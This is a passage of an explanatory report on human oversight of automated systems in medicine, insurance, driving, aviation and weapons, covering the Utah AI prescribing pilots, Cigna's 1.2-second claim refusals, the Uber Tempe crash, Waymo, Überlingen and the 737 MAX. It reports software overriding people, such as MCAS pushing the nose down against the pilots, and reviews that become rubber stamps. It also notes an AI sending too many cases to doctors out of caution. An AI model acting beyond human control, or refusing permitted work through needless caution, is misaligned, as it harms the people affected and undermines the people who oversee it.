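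The study wasn't randomised, so something else may have changed, such as the mix of patients or the workload. The trials above compare AI with doctors who learned to work without it. If the effect is real, those doctors might catch fewer of the AI's errors after ten years of working with it, which would make them a weaker safeguard. A hospital could have its doctors do some examinations without AI to keep in practice, but then some patients would get a less thorough examination for the benefit of later ones.

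### Diagnosis without a doctor

In a few areas, regulators already let software diagnose alone. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which checks for retinal damage caused by diabetes. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes. The software then gives one of two results, referral to an eye specialist or a repeat test in a year, and no doctor has to interpret the photographs. In the 900-patient study that the FDA relied on, the software correctly identified 87.4% of patients with more than mild disease and 89.5% of those without.

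At that accuracy, if 200 of 1,000 patients have the disease, the software finds 175, sends the other 25 home for a year, and refers 84 people who didn't need it. A specialist might well do better on each patient, but many people with diabetes never go for their yearly eye examination. If only 120 of the 200 would have seen a specialist, even a perfect specialist would find 55 fewer cases than the software does at a clinic that all 200 already visit.

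It also helps that the software makes the final decision only for patients it clears. A specialist examines the others before anyone treats them. This arrangement is a much smaller step than automated prescribing. Oxipit's ChestLink received European approval in 2022 on similar terms. It reports on chest X-rays by itself when it is highly confident that nothing is wrong, and leaves the rest to radiologists.

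Breast screening could also let software clear low-risk mammograms without a radiologist. In the MASAI trial, the software was set to give about seven in ten mammograms a low risk score, and a radiologist still read each of these. The number of cancers radiologists found in this group is roughly the number that screening would miss if the software cleared these women alone. A health service could compare that number with how many more cancers its radiologists might find if they spent the time saved on the other three in ten.

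## Prescriptions without a doctor and insurance refusals that need one

Software that declares a patient's eyes or lungs healthy doesn't treat anyone. In October 2026 Utah went further and let an AI prescribe drugs, at first with a doctor's approval and later without it. Other American states have barred health insurers from letting software refuse to cover treatment on medical grounds. Although these policies seem to conflict, treating approvals and refusals differently can be justified because a wrong approval and a wrong refusal often harm different people.

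### Utah withdraws the doctor in stages

Nolla Health, a New York company, began a one-year pilot in Utah on 5 October. Adults with mild or moderate acne pay $4.99 a month, answer a questionnaire and scan their face with a phone. The app can issue a prescription within about 15 minutes. It can choose only from a short list of preapproved treatments applied to the skin, and it refers severe cases to a doctor.

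Utah normally requires a medical licence for prescribing, but its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive some state rules for a trial. The office's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) states that the waiver is not an endorsement and forbids Nolla from disclaiming liability for harm that the AI's outputs cause.

| Stage | Patients | The doctor's part |
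|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Approves every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | Reviews every prescription after the AI has issued it |
| 3 | Everyone after that | Reviews a sample |

Accounts of the later stages differ. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes daily reviews in stage 2 and a weekly sample in stage 3. In an announcement quoted in ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), Nolla promises reviews "at least weekly" in stage 2. In stage 3, it promises reviews of a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or a referral to a doctor.

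The doctor is in the loop only in stage 1. In stage 2, a doctor who spots a mistake can tell the patient to stop using the cream, but the AI has already made the final decision. In stage 3, most patients get a prescription that no doctor sees.

To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with the doctors, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. The first stage must last at least four weeks and the second at least eight, so the third can't start before 28 December 2026.

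The doctors are therefore also measuring how good the AI is, and a doctor who approves everything unread would give it a perfect score. Rubber-stamping in stage 1 would mean that most prescriptions go unchecked sooner. Nolla says that two doctors review each early prescription independently, which helps, but both are judging a prescription the AI has already written. A better test would have them choose a treatment before seeing the AI's, then compare the two.

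A hundred patients is also a small sample. If doctors would agree with only 92% of the AI's prescriptions in the long run, it would still have nearly a one in five chance of reaching 95% in the first hundred. If none of 100 patients has a serious reaction, the true rate could still be as high as 3% (at 95% confidence). After 500 patients without one, it could be as high as 0.6%. That is probably good enough for acne creams, which rarely do serious harm. It would be much less reassuring for birth control, which Nolla is exploring, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. Some contraceptive pills cause blood clots in far fewer than one user in 200, so a group of 500 patients might not include a single case.

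Utah has set a higher standard for Legion, a company whose chatbot renews some psychiatric prescriptions. Legion must reach more than 98% agreement over its first 250 cases and 99% over the next 1,000, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*.

### Results from the first renewal pilot

The only published results come from an earlier pilot, in which an AI from the company Doctronic has since January 2026 handled renewals of 191 common medicines, including psychiatric drugs and birth control pills. A doctor must already have prescribed the drug, and the AI can't change the treatment or renew controlled substances. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, the fee is $4 and a doctor must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug.

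In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. A second doctor reviewed the cases where the first wanted more information, which raised agreement to 97%. Doctors considered 31% of the referrals too cautious.

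For every 1,000 requests, that makes 720 recommended renewals. The first doctor approved about 655 of them, the second approved about 43 more, and neither approved the other 22. The 97% is generous because it counts a renewal as right if either doctor approved it. The second doctor saw only the cases the first had held back, so the second review could only raise the score.

The doctors also worked for Doctronic, though the state has begun an independent review. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found possible vulnerabilities, and the office did not yet have strong evidence of benefits. Seven months into the pilot, doctors were still approving every renewal.

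### Doctors' objections and the case for access

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. They objected that the AI would authorise renewals without the necessary clinical oversight, and the board said it had learned of the pilot only after it was running. The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. That is a good answer about the first phase, but the pilot is meant to test whether doctors can stop reviewing every renewal. For the later phases, the state could only point to its conditions for reaching them and the reviews that would follow.

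The American Medical Association warned of serious risks to patients if doctors have no input, and the Utah Medical Association worried that AI would miss nuances, according to techdatorom's *Utah becomes first state to pilot AI for prescription renewals*. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, said the state had in effect given a medical licence to something that isn't human. Sunil (2026) explains in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* that Bressman and other experts don't necessarily oppose AI prescribing but want it to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can't waive federal law, which may treat the app as a medical device or allow only licensed humans to prescribe.

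Supporters reply that many people can't easily see a doctor. Zach Boyd, who runs Utah's AI office, cited long waits, high prices and a shortage of workers. Nolla's medical adviser would rather have dermatologists treating melanoma than routine acne. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that 125,000 Americans die each year because patients don't take their medicine as prescribed, and said difficulty getting prescriptions accounts for about 30% of the problem.

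Even if those figures are right and the 30% applies to deaths, easier renewals could prevent at most 37,500 of those deaths. The number would be lower, since Pavelle's 30% includes people who can't afford the drug. But access is still a serious argument. For someone who would otherwise run out of blood pressure pills, the alternative to the AI is no treatment rather than a careful doctor. We would need to know how many of the pilots' users are in that position, because the AI may only save a phone call for someone with a smartphone and a regular doctor.

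### Cigna's doctors and the 1.2-second review

American insurers generally pay only for care they consider medically necessary. They require advance approval for some treatments and check others when the bill arrives. Many states already required a doctor to make any refusal on medical grounds, which was supposed to ensure that someone qualified had looked at the case.

In March 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported how this worked at Cigna, one of the largest insurers. A system called PxDX compared the procedure on each bill with the patient's diagnosis. If the two didn't match Cigna's list, the claim went into a batch for a company doctor to refuse. According to internal records, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. That is about 100 hours of work, compared with 25,000 hours if each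 claim had taken five minutes.

Cigna replied that PxDX was simple sorting software, not AI, and that nobody went without care because the checks came after treatment. Patients could still be left with the bill, and even simple software could cause the problem. Cigna had a human in the loop for each of these refusals, but if the records are accurate, that person can't have read the patients' files.

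Patients sued Cigna in California, and in March 2025 a federal judge let part of the case go ahead, including a claim that Cigna had broken its plans' promise that a medical director would decide what was necessary. At that stage a judge assumes that the allegations in the complaint are true, so the ruling did not establish how Cigna's doctors had worked.

The lawsuit against UnitedHealth, filed in Minnesota in November 2023, concerns older patients who needed nursing care after leaving hospital. A tool called nH Predict compares these patients with earlier ones to estimate how long they will need care. The families allege that UnitedHealth used the estimates to cut off payment over the objections of the patients' own doctors. UnitedHealth says that the tool only helps staff plan care and that its medical directors decide on coverage. In February 2025 the judge dismissed five of the seven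 claims, mostly because federal Medicare law overrode them, and let two claims for breach of contract continue. The ruling didn't decide whether the allegations were true.

The complaint's best-known allegation is that nH Predict is wrong 90% of the time. That figure is based on the share of appealed refusals that were reversed, but the complaint says that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Of 100,000 refusals, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals, and nothing is known about the other 99,800. As with YouTube's removals, the reversal rate on appeal probably overstates the overall error rate. But so few people appeal that a company could wrongly refuse many claims and have to correct hardly any.

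A Senate subcommittee provided firmer evidence in October 2024. It found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, as the company was automating more of the process. The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that the software caused the rise or that the extra refusals were wrong.

### What the new insurance laws add

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, does not let software "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a doctor or another licensed professional competent in the relevant field may do so, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history. If an insurer uses AI in the process, the tool may not rely solely on data about groups of patients, and state regulators may inspect it.

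California already allowed only qualified professionals to refuse coverage on medical grounds, so SB 1120 mainly added rules on what they must consider and on the software that advises them. It sets no minimum review time. A doctor who signs a batch of refusals without reviewing each one would break the law, but a regulator would need records like those the reporters obtained to prove it.

State laws from 2026 differ in how much they require of the reviewer. Nebraska's, which took effect in January, forbids insurers to use AI as the sole basis for a medical refusal. An insurer could present a doctor's signature as a second basis, a problem also raised by the word "solely" in European data protection law. Arizona's, which took effect in July, more directly addresses what Cigna's doctors reportedly did. A medical director must review each refusal individually, exercise independent medical judgement,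 and not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source.

State insurance laws don't cover health plans in which employers pay their workers' medical bills themselves, and most Americans with insurance through their job are in such plans. Nor do they cover the Medicare plans in the UnitedHealth case, which come under federal rules. Since 2024, those rules have required a suitably qualified professional to review refusals made on medical grounds.

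### Why a wrong approval differs from a wrong refusal

None of these laws requires a doctor at the insurer to check an approval. If software approves an unnecessary scan, the insurer pays for it, but if it wrongly refuses a scan, the patient may go without or face the bill. The insurer chose the software and can correct it when costs rise, whereas the patient had no say in it. Google's 2019 advice to have a person review the loss of an existing benefit rests on a similar concern.

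Suppose an insurer's software would approve 8,500 of 10,000 requests and refuse 1,500, including 200 it should have approved. At ten minutes per request, doctors would need about 1,670 hours to review them all but only 250 to review the refusals. If the doctors catch 60% of the wrong refusals, 120 more patients get the care they need. If they also wrongly overturn 2% of the 1,300 correct refusals, the insurer pays for 26 unnecessary treatments. No patient loses treatment through a doctor's mistake, because the doctors can only turn refusals into approvals.

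The rule also gives the insurer a small reason to approve inexpensive care. If ten minutes of a doctor's time costs $30, approving a $20 blood test is cheaper than having a doctor review and refuse it. That incentive disappears when doctors refuse claims in batches, at 1.2 seconds each. Insurers recover the cost of wrong approvals through premiums, but this spreads it thinly over everyone instead of leaving one sick person with the whole bill.

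Utah's pilots are structured like the insurance rule. The software can eventually approve by itself, and doubtful cases go to a doctor. But in prescribing, a wrong approval can injure the patient. Some common blood pressure drugs can harm a fetus, so a renewal for someone who has become pregnant could do far more harm than a needless referral. For new prescriptions, the main protection is the short list of drugs the AI can prescribe. Nolla's AI can't prescribe isotretinoin, a pill for severe acne that causes serious birth defects.

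It also matters whether a doctor has already considered the treatment. When an insurer's software reviews a scan, the patient's own doctor has already ordered it, so the software overrides a doctor's decision only when it refuses. A prescription renewal extends a doctor's earlier decision, made when the patient's health may have been different. When Nolla's AI issues a new prescription after stage 1, no doctor has made a decision about the treatment.

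Of every 1,000 requests, Doctronic's AI sent about 87 to a doctor unnecessarily and recommended 22 renewals that neither doctor accepted. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could tune the system to approve more. An insurer that made the same change would mostly be risking its own money. If Doctronic does it, fewer patients will wait for a doctor they didn't need, but some may get a drug they should have stopped taking.

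## Cars and aircraft that leave a person seconds to act

Unlike a doctor, who can take ten minutes to check an AI's prescription, someone supervising a moving car or aircraft may have only a few seconds, which can be less than a person needs to react. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies of automated driving and found that people took about 2.7 seconds on average to take back control. When a hazard leaves much less than that, even a careful supervisor will almost never intervene in time. The designer then has to let the machine act alone or rely on a person who will usually be too late.

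### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with its own driving system, and Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The table is based on the reconstruction of the last seconds by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

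| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Travels at 44 mph | Looks down to where she had put her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other", and predicts that she will stay out of its path | |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, still out of its path | |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in its path, and plans to steer around her | |
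| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle directly in its path, and holds back from braking for one second | |
| About 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | |
| 0.02 | | Turns the wheel |
| 0 | Hits Herzberg at 39 mph | |

Uber had not designed the software to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it kept treating her as a new, stationary object as she walked across the road.

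Uber built in the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car didn't alert the operator when the delay began. Afterwards, the car would brake if it could still prevent a collision within Uber's braking limits. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact. In Tempe, the alert sounded when the car was about 12 feet from Herzberg.

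The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The driver would have had to notice her without the alert, which came far too late to help. Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show, and she had been looking down for five of the last six seconds before the crash.

Automatic braking could have acted in the time that was too short for a person. The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, but Uber switched it off in self-driving mode because its radar might interfere with Uber's and the brakes might receive conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system would have braked 1.4 seconds before impact, and the car would have missed her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed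 ideal sensors, but a British test with a crash dummy also showed that the standard car could stop in time or slow down a great deal.

Uber had made the operator its main safeguard and then weakened that safeguard. Five months before the crash, it cut the operators in each car from two to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Vasquez had covered the route 73 times in self-driving mode, and on the trip that ended in the crash she was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB called this a typical effect of automation complacency and wrote that people are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures, which is close to what Bainbridge argued in 1983.

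When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again and installed a camera that alerted the operator and a supervisor if the operator looked away for several seconds. It also kept Volvo's automatic braking on and let its own software brake to make a crash less severe. The operators still had to watch the road, but the car could now brake in an emergency without them.

### Who took the blame

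Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis to charge Uber. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, which carried at least a year in prison, according to ABC15. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, Newsday (2023) reported.

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes how the person nearest the machine can take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation. The name comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had hardly practised. In Memex's *Moral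 crumple zones*, the columnist John Naughton puts the Uber operator in the same position as those pilots.

Vasquez fits the description only partly. She had a working brake pedal and chose to watch a show, and the NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause. But she didn't decide to turn off Volvo's braking, suppress the alert or have operators work alone. The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. Even if Vasquez deserved her conviction, it can seem odd that she was the only one prosecuted.

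The idea also explains why a company might want a human in the loop who catches very little, since an operator who can't prevent a crash can still take the blame for it. In her abstract in the University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on 'Moral Crumple Zones'*, Elish writes that the phrase "human in the loop" reassures people that human judgement can always overrule automation, but in practice control is spread among many people.

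### Assisted drivers and empty driver's seats

Ordinary car buyers can now get systems that they must supervise, much as Vasquez did. Systems such as Ford's BlueCruise steer and keep their distance from the vehicle ahead, but the driver must stay alert and be ready to take over at any moment. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, warns in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that such supervision is monotonous and that many drivers trust the technology too much. In 2024, IIHS reported little evidence that these systems prevent crashes.

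Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, is the largest American operator of driverless taxis. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to the company.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an IIHS study awaiting journal review, compared Waymo with human drivers in four cities from 2021 to 2024. Companies running driverless cars had to report even trivial scrapes, while people leave about half of their crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read every report and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have told the police about. Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% lower than human drivers'.

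| Crashes with injuries, per million miles | Driverless miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues, 2021–2024 | 50 million | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |

The two comparisons agree on the difference but use very different human baselines. Teoh and colleagues counted the injury crashes that police recorded across each urban area. Waymo added an estimate for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report, and gave more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Without the estimate for unreported crashes, Waymo's overall advantage would be about 74%. In San Francisco, the human baseline is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in Waymo's comparison and 1.27 in Teoh and colleagues'. Waymo's advantage there is 90% by its own figures and 76% by theirs.

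Average drivers include drunk and distracted ones in old cars, so one might prefer a stricter baseline. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports a comparison with a stricter baseline, using insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Against human drivers of recent cars with modern safety features, a group that still includes drunk drivers, Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims, nearly as large a difference as against all drivers.

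Driverless cars have lower injury figures partly because many of them are empty. About half of the driverless Waymos in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted had nobody inside. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, looked at the more serious crashes of driverless cars from several companies. Someone was injured in 28% of them, against 66% of comparable crashes with human drivers. Among driverless cars with passengers, the share was 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. But they can't explain why Waymo has fewer crashes of any kind, or why driverless cars in serious rear-end crashes were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the vehicle in front.

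The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Waymo's own researchers, covers 56.7 million miles. The largest reduction in crash rate relative to human benchmarks was for collisions between vehicles at intersections, where a driver often has very little time to react.

Together, these results are strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers do on the streets where it operates. They don't cover other companies, most of which don't publish their mileage. Deaths are also too rare for the IIHS study to support firm conclusions about them. Waymo had none, but at the human rate only about one would be expected in 50 million miles.

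None of these studies shows whether a person behind the wheel would make a Waymo even safer. Waymo also tests cars with a supervising driver, and Teoh and colleagues counted 25 police-reportable crashes among them. But Waymo publishes only its driverless miles, so outsiders can't calculate a crash rate for the supervised cars and compare it with the driverless rate to see what the human check adds.

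### What the remote staff decide

Waymo's cars can ask people for help. About 70 remote agents are on duty at any time, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). They give advice but don't steer or brake. Only a separate American team that handles crashes and other incidents can move a car, and only when the car has stopped. If Waymo had about 3,000 cars, there were more than 40 for each agent on duty, so the agents can't have been watching the road for all of them.

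The car therefore makes every decision that must be made within seconds. In January 2026, a Waymo travelling at 17 mph hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. The NTSB found that the car braked by itself and that a remote agent called the emergency services afterwards.

Other companies divide the work in a similar way. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told a US senator that its trucks follow a remote suggestion only when they can do so safely. If nobody answers a request, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. This is threshold review without the time pressure, because the truck can wait somewhere safe while a person thinks.

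The person can still be wrong. In Austin in January 2026, a Waymo stopped for a school bus and sent a remote agent a query about whether the bus had active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, according to the NTSB. There was no crash, but the car should have kept waiting. A rule letting the car refuse unsafe advice might not have helped, because the road past the bus may well have looked clear.

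Waymo's software also made this mistake without human input. The company recalled its cars in December 2025 after Texas officials said the vehicles had illegally passed school buses at least 19 times, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). In November 2026 the federal road safety regulator opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school buses, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). A fleet can be much safer than human drivers on average and still repeat one dangerous error, because every car runs the same software. The remedy is to have someone study the whole fleet's records, since a supervisor in one car might never see the problem.

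### American rules on removing the driver

No general federal rule requires a person behind the wheel. The federal government regulates the vehicle, and the states decide who or what may drive it. Arizona lets a company operate cars without a driver once it has certified, among other things, that they can stop themselves safely if the system fails. California requires one permit for driverless testing and another for public use, and the company must keep a communication link to the car. A 2025 Texas law requires state authorisation for commercial driverless services. A car without a steering wheel or other usual controls has generally needed an exemption from federal equipment standards, which has made the controls harder to remove than the driver.

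Companies must report crashes to the federal regulator but not how many miles they drive, so the regulator can't calculate most companies' crash rates. Remote staff get even less attention. In March 2026 Senator Ed Markey asked federal officials to investigate how companies use them, complaining of "a stunning lack of transparency", according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

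### Überlingen and the rule for conflicting orders

People in aviation have had longer to work out who should decide when there are only seconds to act. Airliners carry a collision warning system called TCAS. When two aircraft get too close, their units exchange signals and instruct one crew to climb and the other to descend. Pilots are expected to start responding within five seconds.

On 1 July 2002 a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo jet were approaching each other at the same height over Überlingen, in southern Germany. An air traffic controller in Zurich noticed late and told the Russian crew to descend about 43 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later, the aircraft's automatic collision avoidance system (TCAS) told the Russian crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend. The controller, who couldn't see these instructions, then repeated the order to descend. The Russian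 crew obeyed the controller and the cargo crew obeyed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

Either order might have worked if both crews had followed the same source. The German investigators found that international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, so the Russian crew had to decide within seconds which order to follow. There had been a warning in January 2001, when two Japanese airliners narrowly missed each other after one crew followed a controller instead of TCAS.

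In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization made it explicit that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction even if a controller says otherwise, unless following it would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports such an instruction, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the conflict is over. The pilot still moves the controls but has little left to decide, and some Airbus aircraft now fly the manoeuvre automatically. The rule suits this emergency because the two aircraft's TCAS units coordinate with each other, while the controller sees where the aircraft were a few seconds earlier.

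The controller had been working alone at two screens while a colleague rested, with part of the conflict alarm switched off for maintenance. In 2004, a man who had lost his wife and two children in the crash killed the controller. A Swiss court later convicted four other employees of the air traffic control company, including managers, of negligent homicide, so the people who had arranged the work were held criminally responsible, unlike in Tempe.

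### A system that takes the controls and gives them back

A warning system such as TCAS can't help a fighter pilot who has blacked out in a hard turn or lost track of which way is up. Since 2014 the US Air Force has fitted F-16s with an automatic ground collision avoidance system, which continuously compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up hard and returns control to the pilot.

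In 2016 a student pilot in Arizona passed out during a training flight, and the F-16 dived at full power. The instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover, but the jet's automatic ground collision avoidance system pulled the aircraft up before the student could. Lockheed Martin, which builds the F-16 and helped develop the system, credits it with saving at least 12 aircraft and 13 pilots.

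The designers put preventing crashes third, after doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way. The system therefore waits until the last moment, when almost any pilot who was able to pull up would already have done so. This means it seldom overrides a pilot unnecessarily, because one who is deliberately flying close to the ground will usually turn away before it acts. The pilot can also override the system. The machine steps in only when the human has failed to act, which reverses the usual arrangement.

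### Pilots against the 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX also had software that could move the controls without a pilot's approval, but its pilots had to counter that software to save the aircraft. The software, called MCAS, pushed the nose down if a sensor showed the nose was too high. It relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. When that sensor failed on a Lion Air flight in October 2018, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The captain countered it more than 20 times before handing over to the first officer, who couldn't keep control of the aircraft. All 189 people on board died.

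Boeing's safety analysis had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. A congressional investigation later found that one of Boeing's own pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a 2012 simulator test. In the accident, the crew also faced several other alarms caused by the same faulty sensor. The night before, another crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft and landed safely by switching off the motor that MCAS used, with help from a third pilot who happened to be riding in the cockpit.

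After the crash, regulators and Boeing told pilots about that switch. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines crew used it, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail surface by hand. They turned the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and 157 people died. The following month, Boeing's chief executive said that in some cases pilots had not completely followed procedures, which fits Elish's idea.

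The pilots had the authority to override MCAS, but the first crew didn't know it existed and the second had too little time. Regulators let the aircraft fly again from late 2020, after Boeing changed the software to compare two sensors, act only once each time the sensors showed the nose too high, and never push the nose down harder than the pilots could pull it up. Better training alone would have left the pilots to catch a fault that the software could detect by comparing the sensors.

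The military ground collision avoidance system and the civil MCAS differ less in how much control they have than in how often they intervene by mistake. The military system acts on a prediction that is rarely wrong and then returns control to the pilot, whereas MCAS acted on a single faulty reading and kept acting. An emergency is therefore a good reason to give a machine control only if its designers have shown that it seldom intervenes by mistake. Whether a system meets that condition is also a question in air defence.

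### One pilot in the cockpit

Manufacturers and airlines have considered flying with fewer pilots. One proposal would leave a single pilot at the controls during the cruise while the other rests. In 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published research concluding that, with current cockpits, this could not be sufficiently shown to be as safe as having two pilots at work. The concerns included a pilot falling ill or asleep while alone, the loss of cross-checking between pilots, and the grogginess of a pilot who has just woken up.

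Time is also a concern when one pilot flies alone while another rests. The captain of Air France flight 447 was resting when the autopilot switched off, and he got back to the cockpit about a minute and a half later. The aircraft hit the sea less than three minutes after he returned, although two other pilots had been at the controls throughout. A single pilot would have had to diagnose the fault, fly the aircraft and wake a colleague at the same time.

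## Weapons and the decision to use force

Armed forces also use machines that act faster than anyone can check them, and a mistake can kill people who had no part in the decision. American policy doesn't require a person to approve every strike, and no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. In the two best-documented failures below, people were involved in the decision to fire but didn't prevent the mistake.

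### What the American directive requires

The main American rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. Designers must ensure that a weapon's commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that the phrase calls for human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, not for manual control of it. It doesn't mean that a human approves each strike. A 2018 government paper called "appropriate" a flexible term that can mean different things for different weapons, and even for different functions of the same weapon.

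Suppose a commander sends a drone to circle over a ten-kilometre square for an hour and destroy any enemy radar that switches on. The commander has chosen the place, the time and the type of target, perhaps with great care. But nobody decides to strike a particular radar or checks whether an ambulance has parked beside it before the drone attacks.

| Type of weapon | Who selects the target | Arrangement | Senior review |
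|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator | Human in the loop | Not required |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon, but an operator can stop it | Human on the loop | Required, except for certain defensive uses |
| Other autonomous | The weapon | Full automation | Required, unless it uses only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment |

Even with a semi-autonomous weapon, one human decision can cover several targets. An operator may select a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not "any tank of this model", which is too general.

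A weapon that needs senior review goes through it twice. Before formal development, it needs approval from the Pentagon's under secretaries for policy and for research, and from the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before troops receive it, it needs approval again, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. The officials check the legal review, the testing and the training. They also check that the weapon keeps its attacks within the time and area the commander intended and, if it can't, breaks off or prompts the operator for more input. This is closer to Green's institutional oversight than to a human in the loop, because officials examine the weapon in advance rather than each decision to fire. The public doesn't vote on these approvals, but Congress must receive an annual report on approvals and deployments until 2029.

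The defensive exception covers situations with the least time to decide. A supervised weapon does not need senior review if it protects a base, ship or vehicle and fires only at equipment, such as incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need, though Congress must now be told of any waiver.

Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous depends partly on how the military intends to use it. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, some weapons can already operate fully autonomously but count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. The Pentagon's directive forbids commanders to use such a weapon autonomously without approval, but this restriction may exist only in written policy.

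Advocates and experts told Breaking Defense that the 2023 version, which replaced one from 2012, added no major new limits. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty, complained that the new version missed a chance to clarify the ambiguous wording about human judgement.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to produce another update of the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The deadline passed on 3 September, but the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new version. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) had asked how the Pentagon would manage the risks if a quick rewrite shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

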